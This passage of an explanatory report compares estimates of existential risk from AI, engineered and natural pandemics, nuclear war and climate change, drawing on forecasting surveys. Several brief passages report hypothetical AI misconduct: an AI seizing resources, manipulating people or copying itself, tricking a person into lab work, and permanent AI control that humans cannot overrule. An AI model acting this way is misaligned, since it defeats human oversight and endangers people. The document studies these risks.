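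AI researchers are divided over the idea of an intelligence explosion. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that many of them reject it, even though a leading machine learning conference planned a workshop on self-improving AI that year. Others take it seriously enough to study its consequences. Academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, helped write *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The argument for AI risk doesn't need an explosion, since people could also lose control of AI gradually. But without one they would have more chances to notice a problem and fix it, so the later steps in the argument would be weaker.

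Other sceptics object that nobody has shown how software could kill everyone. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a claim is scientific only if people could prove it wrong. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, said that designing a deadly virus on a computer is a long way from making one, because each step has to happen in the right order and at the right temperature. XPT participants argued that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would gain little from using the resources needed to kill them.

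Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, replied that an AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. XPT participants who gave high estimates argued that there are many possible methods and only one has to succeed once. These replies show that extinction is conceivable, but they don't establish how likely it is.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) partly meets Khlaaf's demand for testable claims. It turned interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters into 75 forecasting questions whose answers can be checked against events. One question is whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, because it has seized resources, manipulated people or copied itself. Repeated negative answers would weaken the case that AI will kill everyone, though a positive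 answer wouldn't prove it. The superforecasters found questions about concrete harm the most informative, above all whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective.

The lack of a clear path from AI to extinction is a stronger objection to extinction estimates than to the wider concern about existential catastrophe, because an AI could take permanent control of the world without killing everyone. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report thought extremely bad outcomes from AI were about five times as likely as extinction, and found the focus on extinction potentially misleading. The 2023 project counted unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, but defined collapse as a world economy below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years. A world in which billions of people lived comfortably under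 AI systems they could never overrule would not have counted. The AI Impacts question about "severe disempowerment" might well include such a world, which is one reason its figures can't be read as the chance that everyone dies.

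## Why are engineered pandemics rated above natural ones?

Disease has killed more people than any other kind of disaster, but no known pandemic has come close to killing everyone. According to Our World in Data, estimates for the 1918 influenza range from 17.4 million to 100 million deaths, or between 1% and 5.6% of the roughly 1.8 billion people then alive. For Covid-19, WHO's *World health statistics 2026* puts the deaths above normal levels in 2020–2023 at 22.1 million, or just under 0.3% of humanity. That is about three times the 7.0 million deaths that countries reported, partly because it includes deaths caused by disrupted health care. Some earlier pandemics were worse. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites an estimate that the plague of Justinian killed over 10% of the world's population in the sixth century. According to Our World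 in Data, the Black Death killed 50 to 60% of Europe's population.

To estimate the chance of a severe natural pandemic, teams in the XPT looked at how often one had killed more than 1% of humanity within five years. According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, they most often arrived at an annual chance of 0.3% to 0.35%, which implies 20–24% by 2100. But the median forecast was only 3.6% among superforecasters and 8.1% among specialists in biological risk. Most forecasters thought that vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance had made pandemics less deadly, though some noted that travel now spreads infections faster. The historical rate is also uncertain, since even the 1918 influenza killed just under 1% of humanity by the lowest estimate.

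### Why natural diseases rarely wipe out a species

People who die quickly from a disease have little time to infect others, so natural selection often favours strains that are less deadly but spread better. To cause human extinction, a disease would also have to reach remote communities, overcome rare genetic resistance and outpace efforts to detect and treat it.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie found few recorded cases of disease driving a species extinct. Most of the species were amphibians, and the only mammal they mention is a rat from Christmas Island. Unlike a species confined to one island, humans live on every continent, so an epidemic might miss some distant populations.

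Disease has nearly destroyed some human populations, especially when several new diseases arrived at once among people with no immunity. After contact with Europeans, the Western Abenaki of North America lost 98% of their population. The same loss worldwide today would leave about 160 million people alive. Extinction in the XPT meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained, so all but about 1 in 1.6 million would have to die.

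### What changes when people design a pathogen

No existing disease combines the worst features of all the others. Untreated rabies kills almost everyone who develops it, but it hardly ever spreads between people. The 1918 influenza reached nearly every community on Earth, but most people who caught it recovered. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that evolution is unlikely to combine such traits but that biotechnology might, because a designer can aim for a combination that natural selection would eliminate. Scientists have already published controversial experiments that made viruses more contagious, deadlier or harder to treat. However, a designed pathogen would evolve as it spread and might become milder.

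A natural outbreak starts by chance, and health workers sometimes contain it. Someone who releases a pathogen deliberately can choose the time and place, and try again if the outbreak dies out.

More people also gain the necessary skills and equipment as biotechnology gets cheaper and easier to use. Ord points out that very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but that a larger pool of capable people is more likely to include one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 person in 10 million has this motive. A pool of 1,000 capable people would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one, and a pool of a million would have nearly a 1 in 10 chance. This assumes that capable people are as likely as anyone else to have the motive, and that one person could cause such a pandemic alone.

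A few groups have wanted to cause human extinction. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons for that purpose, and the Gaia Liberation Front argued for using engineered viruses, but neither had the ability. Most of the Swiss life scientists who took part in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other criminal and terrorist threats. Participants pointed out that the tools had existed for years and that the only large-scale misuse of research had been the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States. That record is less reassuring about a period in which many more people will have better tools.

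### Laboratory accidents and weapons programmes

A dangerous pathogen can also escape from scientists who mean no harm. Ord thinks the record of laboratory escapes is much worse than most people realise. He said in his 2024 talk that credible investigations were about evenly split on whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. If it did, a laboratory accident has already killed more than 20 million people.

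Millett and Snyder-Beattie start from a 2015 risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in American research on potential pandemic pathogens would cause a global pandemic. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four on the assumption that the United States does a quarter of such research. This gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year, or 1.6% to 55% over a century. XPT participants also forecast smaller accidents. The median superforecaster expected 0.68 laboratory escapes that kill at least 1,000 people by 2050, and the median biorisk expert expected 0.5. The totals can be fractions because an outbreak of disputed origin counts in proportion to the chance that it came from a laboratory.

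Governments have far more money and expertise than any cult, and for most of the twentieth century at least one had an offensive biological weapons programme. The Soviet programme, which ran until 1992, developed agents that were deadlier, hardier and more difficult to diagnose or treat. Historians have recorded 18 uses or possible uses of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000. Japanese attacks on Chinese towns averaged 330 casualties each, though one led to an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

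Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had tried to build a biological weapon capable of ending humanity. They worry that a state might want one as a deterrent, especially if the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, broke down. In the XPT, the median biorisk expert forecast that specialists in 2050 would believe 10.5 countries had active biological weapons programmes, and the median superforecaster forecast seven.

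### How large is the risk?

The XPT's biorisk experts were much more worried about engineered pathogens than the superforecasters were. The two groups' median estimates of the chance that a natural pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 were nearly the same, but the experts' median estimate for extinction from a natural pathogen was more than five times as high.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
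|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogen kills over 10% of humanity | 1% | 0.85% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 10% of humanity | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

All four sets of estimates put engineered pandemics above natural ones, but by very different margins. The superforecasters thought an engineered pathogen about six times as likely as a natural one to cause extinction. The ratio was 40 for the 2008 conference participants and 100 for the biorisk experts. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30, is over 300 times his estimate for natural ones.

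Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, and their forecasts are hard to reconcile. Their median forecast was zero biological attacks killing over 100,000 people by 2050, yet they gave engineered pathogens a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. They may have expected most of the danger after 2050. Williams suggests they may have had other routes to extinction in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen, or may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes.

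Millett and Snyder-Beattie used the 2008 survey for one estimate and calculated others from data on accidents, terrorism and war. For terrorism, they relied on earlier research which found that deaths from chemical and biological attacks roughly follow a power law:

P(an attack kills more than *N* people) ≈ *N*^(−0.5)

An attack a hundred times deadlier is therefore ten times rarer. With *N* set at five billion, each attack has about a 1 in 71,000 chance of killing at least that many people. They assumed one attack a year, and a 10% chance that so many deaths would eventually lead to extinction, for example because society broke down. The risk of extinction is then about 1 in 710,000 a year. The table converts their results to risks per century.

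| Source of risk | Main assumptions | Extinction risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Research accidents and misuse | 1 in 10,000 resulting pandemics is existential | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Terrorism | One attack a year; 10% of those that kill over five billion lead to extinction | 1 in 7,100 |
| War | A new war every two years; biological weapons cause 10% of the deadliest; 10% of those lead to extinction | 1 in 20,000 |

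The terrorism estimate is close to the superforecasters' 0.01%, but this may be a coincidence. Most past attacks killed few people or nobody, so extending the pattern to billions of deaths goes far beyond the data. The 10% and 1 in 10,000 figures are guesses. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think the main danger is that biotechnology will make advanced weapons much easier to build. They call the models conservative because the models rely on the past and leave this out. People who give estimates of 1% or more do so mostly because they expect this change.

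### How much could AI help?

AI could speed up this change by giving untrained people advice that once required an expert. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 people in 2028. An epidemic of that size would be far from an existential catastrophe.

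The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030, but the institute and the nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

The experts also estimated the annual risk if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. They put it at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models closed and protected them against misuse, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders. The experts thus thought these safeguards could remove nearly all the added risk, though this is a forecast rather than a result from testing them.

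A later survey is a reason not to take the jump to 1.5% too literally. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a similar question after o3 had matched the virologists. Their median was still 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. These were different people, so they may have been less worried to begin with, or may have doubted that a high score on a written test would mean success in a laboratory.

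In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work in biology. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that represented stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

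Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference far from statistically significant. The AI group did better on most of the separate tasks and had a higher completion rate on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

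So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters, who expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. Virologists expected 30% and 40%, which made them the least accurate group. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a human-caused outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

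The trial shows that AI models with high test scores in mid-2025 did not make novices much better at practical work. Later models could help more. Some of the AI group's problems came from models that gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and better models should make fewer such mistakes. Lack of manual skill may be a longer-lasting obstacle, but NTI's *Risky Business* reports that automated laboratories are removing the need for years of hands-on training. The trial also did not measure how much AI could help trained biologists, who are better able to spot a wrong answer. A real attempt would be harder than the trial, though, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or carry out the whole process.

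Forecasters expected a repeat of the trial to find a 7% success rate in the AI group in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Their record of predicting AI progress gives little reason to rely on those figures. If a repeat found 25% success with AI and 5% without, the median forecaster would raise their estimate of the annual risk of a large human-caused outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Living things generally use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be a synthetic organism built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium.

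In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) called for broad discussion of this danger before anyone creates such an organism. Two of the 38 authors later wrote in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria could be possible within 10 to 30 years and could pose an extraordinary threat. The authors include two Nobel laureates, and some had spent years working towards the technology they now oppose, so the warning is hard to dismiss as outsiders' alarm.

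A mirror bacterium could undermine some of the usual reasons for thinking that disease can't kill everyone. If it could live in soil and water and infect animals and crops as well as people, survivors could not escape it just by avoiding one another. But nobody has made one, and it might struggle to grow because most natural food has the opposite handedness. Building one to test this would create the hazard the scientists want to avoid.

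The warning came with a long technical report on the risks to people, other animals, plants and the environment. According to *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*, researchers were to meet in Manchester and at the National University of Singapore to examine the findings and discuss how to prevent the risks. The technology is probably at least a decade away, so scientists have an unusual chance to agree on limits before anyone can build it.

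### Killing many people and killing everyone

The XPT's superforecasters and biorisk experts disagreed most about whether an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill nearly everyone. Dividing each group's median forecast for the second outcome by its median for the first gives a rough chance of 1 in 80 for the superforecasters and 1 in 3 for the experts.

The case for the lower figure is that each step towards extinction is harder than the last. Isolated communities might never meet the pathogen, and some people might resist it. Everyone else would have time to hide, change their behaviour and develop treatments. Covid-19 vaccines, for example, were ready within a year. Many XPT forecasters also doubted that anyone would choose such a weapon, because it is hard to develop and its users cannot aim it. A state that released one could lose its own population.

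Those who give higher estimates reply that these obstacles have held against natural diseases, which nobody designed to overcome them. Some XPT forecasters thought creating dangerous pathogens would be easier than defending against them. A group that wants everyone dead would not care that it couldn't aim a biological weapon, and a state without nuclear weapons might build a biological one as a threat and then lose control of it. Society might also collapse after a pandemic that left many survivors. But even Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that 90% of attacks that killed over five billion people would not lead to extinction. If 98% of people died, the 160 million survivors would still far outnumber the people alive when the first cities appeared.

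The sceptical arguments are good reasons to doubt an estimate as high as 1 in 30. But they don't make natural pandemics the greater extinction risk, because the same obstacles would apply to a natural pathogen, with nobody working to overcome them.

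## Could nuclear war or climate change end civilisation for good?

Nuclear war or climate change could kill a large share of humanity, but nobody has found a convincing way for either to kill everyone. Nuclear war and extreme warming would hit some regions much harder than others, and neither would pursue survivors as a hostile AI might. This helps explain why most rankings put both below AI as causes of extinction, and why Ord's also puts them below engineered pandemics. But civilisation might still collapse and never recover, and a disaster with many survivors might make a second, worse one more likely.

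### How likely is a nuclear war?

The closest the world has come to nuclear war was probably the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States confronted the Soviet Union over nuclear missiles in Cuba. 80,000 Hours describes two moments when war could have started. In the first, American leaders had resolved to invade Cuba without another meeting if they lost a spy plane. They lost one the next day, but President Kennedy called a meeting anyway and decided against invading. Some commanders in Cuba had the authority to use tactical nuclear weapons against an invasion. In the second, American ships dropped dummy depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its captain, who had no radio contact, thought the charges were real and that a world war had begun. He ordered an attack with a nuclear torpedo but needed the consent of other senior officers, and one, Vasili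 Arkhipov, refused. Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war at "between one in three and even".

A false alarm could also start a nuclear war. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the system was wrong. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the satellite alert.

These incidents show how much has depended on a few people, but they aren't enough to estimate the probability of nuclear war. If ten incidents each had a 5% chance of causing a war, the chance of at least one war would have been 40%. If each had a 0.5% chance, the total would have been only 5%, and the stories would sound just as alarming. The 81 years since Nagasaki aren't enough either, because even with a risk of 1% a year, there would have been a 44% chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long.

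*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts so far. In it, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The table compares their median answers with those from earlier surveys.

| Survey | Event | Forecast | Implied annual rate |
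|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| XPT experts, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dead by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dead by 2100 | 4% | 0.05% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | 10 million dead by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | 10 million dead by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

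The two superforecaster estimates are hard to reconcile. A war that kills a tenth of humanity is about 80 times deadlier than one that kills 10 million people and should be much rarer, yet the implied annual rates are the same. The two surveys had different participants, and the forecasters in 2022 may have expected the risk to grow later in the century. People may also adjust their estimates too little when the size of the disaster changes.

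The experts in 2024 spread the risk fairly evenly over five possible conflicts, assigning slightly more to Russia–NATO than to China–United States, the Korean Peninsula, India–Pakistan or Israel–Iran. The median expert saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. On these figures, the risk is 10% if China invades and about 3.3% if it doesn't, which gives the overall 5% when weighted by the chance of an invasion. The survey had very few participants from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where four of the five conflicts would probably begin.

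Forecasts for shorter periods can differ even more. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%, and thought an accident or false alarm was the most likely way for the conflict to turn nuclear. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the risk of dying in the next month from a Russian nuclear weapon exploding over London, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). Their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion, a factor of four million.

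All these forecasts predate February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired without a successor. The treaty had capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Each country has over 5,000 warheads in total, so it could deploy more without building any, though a build-up isn't inevitable.

### From burning cities to famine

Physicists once worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they ruled this out. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins consider nuclear winter the most credible route from nuclear war to a worldwide catastrophe. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. They cite Xia and colleagues (2022), who modelled how six sizes of nuclear war would affect the climate, crops and fisheries. In the largest, 4,400 warheads directly kill 360 million people, about 5% of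 the world's population in 2010, the year most of the food data comes from. The famine afterwards could kill more than ten times as many.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, describes the steps that lead to such a famine. The intense heat from a nuclear explosion can start fires kilometres away. The blast wave that follows blows out some flames but starts new fires in damaged buildings. If there is enough fuel, separate fires can merge into a firestorm with a strong column of rising air. Where there is less, the fire tends to spread along a front driven by the wind.

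Soot, like the dust from a large eruption, can last for years only if it reaches the stratosphere. Sunlight warms the soot, which makes it rise further. Scientists saw this happen after forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20, but those fires produced at most 20,000 tonnes of soot. The smallest war in the table below would put 250 times as much into the stratosphere.

| Soot in the stratosphere | Warheads | Direct deaths | Largest fall in crop calories | People without food after two years |
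|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 | 27 million | about 7% | 255 million |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 | 164 million | about 50% | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 | 360 million | about 90% | 5.3 billion |

The first two rows are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is a war between Russia and the United States with its allies. In the smallest war, farmland cools by up to 1.5°C, and in the largest by nearly 15°C. At the coldest point of the last ice age, the world averaged about 5°C colder than now. In another simulation of a full-scale war, reported by the science magazine Eos, sunlight at the surface fell by about 75% and rainfall by 58%. The cooling peaks within a few years and lasts about a decade. Even a 7% fall in crop production would be larger than any since records began in 1961.

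For the famine figures, Xia and colleagues assumed that countries stop trading food, that stores run out in the first year, and that people eat half of the crops they would normally feed to animals. If people ate all of those crops, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even after the war in the middle row. The death toll therefore depends heavily on how governments behave. Xia and colleagues left out some factors that would make the famine worse, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and damage from ultraviolet light, and others that would make it less severe, such as greenhouses, hardier crops and emergency foods.

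### Would the soot rise high enough?

Scientists largely agree that a lot of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the Earth. They disagree about how much a nuclear war would send there (Ross, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, 2025). *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two teams that studied such a war. Mills and colleagues, at two universities and the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, concluded that it would cause a global nuclear winter, while Reisner and colleagues, at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, concluded that it would not. The teams made different assumptions about the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow an explosion over a crowded city.

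In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, the Los Alamos team reported that none of its simulations produced a nuclear winter. Significant temperature effects lasted at most five years and occurred mainly in the far north. The team cited large forest fires and volcanic eruptions in support of its results.

Past wars can't settle the dispute. Firestorms destroyed several cities in the Second World War, but too few to cause cooling that scientists could distinguish from ordinary variations in the weather. Modern cities also contain different materials, and nobody knows how well a collapsed concrete building would burn.

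Ross notes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe cooling, while those at nuclear weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. The weapons laboratories have a stake in the answer, because threatening to strike first makes less sense if an attack would starve the attacker's own population. But the scientists who first warned of nuclear winter also hoped to influence policy, and neither group's motives show whose assumptions about fires are correct. Reisner himself told Eos that the effect of a nuclear war on the climate was still unresolved.

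The National Academies concluded that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well, but know much less about which targets countries would attack, how cities would burn and how people would react. They didn't choose between the two sides or run their own models, and their review left out radioactive fallout. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

The largest war the National Academies proposed for future research involves 2,000 warheads, because they assumed that each country would keep half its stockpile in reserve. If soot increased in proportion to the number of warheads, this war would produce about 68 million tonnes, less than half the amount in Xia and colleagues' worst case. It would produce even less if many of the targets were military sites away from cities.

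### From a nuclear war to the end of civilisation

Even if the highest soot estimates are right, at least a billion people would still have food two years after the largest war in the table. In the simulations, Australia keeps enough wheat to feed its population, and New Zealand suffers less than most countries, though both would probably receive many refugees. Ord knew of no way such a war could lead to extinction, and no solid account of how it could permanently end civilisation.

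If the annual rates from the 2024 survey stayed the same for a century, the total risk of a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people would be about 22% according to the experts and 5% according to the superforecasters. Ord's estimate of 0.1% for existential catastrophe would then mean that between 1 in 220 and 1 in 50 such wars would end civilisation for good. 80,000 Hours finds it hard to believe that the existential risk over the next century is below 0.3%, which would raise the range to between 1 in 74 and 1 in 16. These figures are averages, and an all-out war between Russia and the United States would be more dangerous than most such wars.

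### How much could the Earth warm?

Ord says that to estimate the damage from climate change, we need to know how much carbon people will emit, how much warming this will cause, and how much harm the warming will do. The answers to the first two questions have become more reassuring.

Many of the most severe predictions assume the highest of four standard emissions scenarios, but emissions are now on a path between the lowest two. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries fully carry out their pledges.

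The warming also depends on climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Doubling it would cause about 1.2°C of warming by itself, but feedbacks add more. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. The old likely range, which stood for about 40 years, left about a 1 in 6 chance that the sensitivity was above 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) now gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a 95% chance that the figure is below 5°C.

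Ord points out that people lowered the risk by cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been, whereas the research on climate sensitivity showed that the risk had been lower all along than scientists feared.

Each doubling of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming, so a rough formula is:

eventual warming ≈ climate sensitivity × log₂(carbon dioxide concentration ÷ 280)

The 280 is the concentration of carbon dioxide before industrialisation, in parts per million. Warming is proportional to climate sensitivity, so if current policies would cause 2.8°C of warming with a sensitivity of 3°C, they would cause about 4.7°C with a sensitivity of 5°C. The oceans warm slowly, so some of this warming would come after 2100.

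Warming of 4.7°C would be disastrous for many countries, but 80,000 Hours thinks even 13°C would probably not directly cause human extinction. The Earth was more than 10°C hotter about 50 million years ago, and mammals flourished. This is only limited reassurance, because those mammals didn't depend on farms and cities, and the climate changed far more slowly then.

Some feedbacks could cause more warming than the formula predicts. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a model in which low clouds that reflect sunlight break up at about 1,300 parts per million, adding another 8°C. At that concentration, the formula gives 5.5 to 9°C for the IPCC's likely range of sensitivity, so the total could reach 17°C. But the level today is about 430, and it would take nearly 300 years to reach 1,300 at a steady increase of 3 parts per million a year. Thawing permafrost could speed this up by releasing methane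 and carbon dioxide. The scientists who built the cloud model stress that its results are very uncertain.

Kemp and colleagues (2022) argue in *Climate Endgame* that researchers have neglected such worst cases, leaving them "dangerously unexplored" (reported by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins). This is a fair objection to very confident low estimates, because if few people have looked for ways extreme warming could end civilisation, their failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. But neglect doesn't make these outcomes likely, and the newer evidence on emissions and climate sensitivity has lowered their probability.

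### When one disaster makes another more likely

Climate change could also contribute indirectly to an existential catastrophe as a risk factor, a stress that makes other catastrophes more likely or harder to survive. For example, warming might ruin harvests, drive people across borders and increase tension between countries with nuclear weapons.

Climate change could matter more as a risk factor than as a direct danger. If it raised every other existential risk by a twentieth, a figure invented for illustration, Ord's total of 1 in 6 would rise by about 0.8 percentage points. That is eight times the 0.1% risk he assigns to climate change itself. The same increase applied to the superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction would add only 0.05 percentage points. A realistic figure would require evidence about how warming affects wars, pandemics and the development of dangerous technology.

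Risk factors also make tables of separate risks harder to interpret. If warming contributed to a nuclear war, a table might list the deaths only under nuclear war, which would make climate change look less dangerous than it was. Listing them under both would count the same deaths twice.

Nuclear war is a risk factor for other catastrophes, because a country that had lost its hospitals, laboratories and government would struggle to contain a pandemic. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think that several stresses acting together probably made some past mass extinctions so severe. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, for example, struck after huge volcanic eruptions had already damaged the environment. However, a story in which warming causes a war, the war causes a famine and an engineered virus kills the survivors may sound more convincing than a simple one, even though each extra event makes it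 less likely.

### Would a collapse be permanent?

After the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, about as many people would have enough food as were alive in 1800, when the Industrial Revolution was already under way. They would still have domesticated crops and animals, books, and metal they could salvage from ruined cities. People developed farming and cities independently in several parts of the world, so survivors who lost both could probably develop them again.

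Industry is a harder case because it began only once and then spread. People have already used much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. Survivors could use charcoal, water power and scrap metal, but nobody has shown that a society could industrialise again that way. Survivors might also lose skills that few people write down. 80,000 Hours considers it unclear whether civilisation could recover from a nuclear war.

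A slow recovery might not be an existential catastrophe. People took roughly 10,000 years to get from the first farms to modern industry. If natural hazards have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity each century, the risk of extinction while survivors repeated that process would be about 1%. Even at 1 in 870 per century, the highest rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered reasonably consistent with our survival record, the risk would be about 11%.

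The climate would recover much sooner from a nuclear winter than from extreme warming. Most of the soot would be gone within about a decade, but some of the extra carbon dioxide would stay in the air for thousands of years. Survivors of a climate collapse would therefore have to rebuild in the conditions that had ruined their farms, or move to places that were still cool enough to farm.

Recovery would also bring back the ability to build nuclear weapons. A civilisation with a 90% chance of recovering from each collapse would have less than a 50% chance of surviving seven collapses.

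## Does the public think the risks are smaller than experts do?

The answer depends on how researchers ask the question. Members of the public give answers close to the experts' when they state the chance of extinction as a percentage, but the same people's answers can be nearly a million times lower when they state it as odds. Early in its argument, the 80,000 Hours article claims that people greatly underrate the risks, a claim that relies mainly on surveys in which very low answers were common.

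### Greenberg's surveys

In 2017 Spencer Greenberg, a social science researcher, asked Americans how likely humans were to go extinct within 50 years. The median answer in his first survey was 1 in 10 million. He repeated the survey three times and got higher medians, up to 1 in 100, which is 100,000 times the first.

According to 80,000 Hours, over 30% of respondents in each survey put the chance of extinction below 1 in 10 million. Even in the survey with the highest median, 39% put it below 1 in 10,000. But between 11% and 18% of respondents thought extinction at least as likely as not, which pulled the mean estimates up to between 11% and 18%. Because so many answers were very low or very high, few fell in the middle, and a small change in who takes part can move the median a long way. Some of the high answers may not have been estimates, since people sometimes answer "50%" when they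 have no idea.

Greenberg found his respondents through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Its users tend to be aged 20 to 40 and better educated than average, so they don't represent all Americans, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. 80,000 Hours also argues in its notes that many other studies miss very low estimates, because people rarely answer 0.00001% unless it is listed as an option. That criticism is fair, but listing such a low figure may also suggest to people that it is a sensible answer.

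### The same people, asked twice

The XPT's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates recruited online. The table compares the public's median estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100 with those of the tournament's participants.

| Cause | Public, as a percentage | Public, as "1 in X" | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 2% | – | 0.074% | 0.55% |
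| Any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 1% | 6% |

The public's estimates of the risk from AI and from any cause fall between the superforecasters' and the experts'. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this made him wonder whether the organisers had learned anything by asking the specialists. But similar estimates don't show that the public knows as much as the other two groups, and the Forecasting Research Institute later found it much less accurate than either on short-term questions.

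The organisers then surveyed the same people again and showed them ten events with known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time respondents gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their median estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause and 600,000 for extinction from AI.

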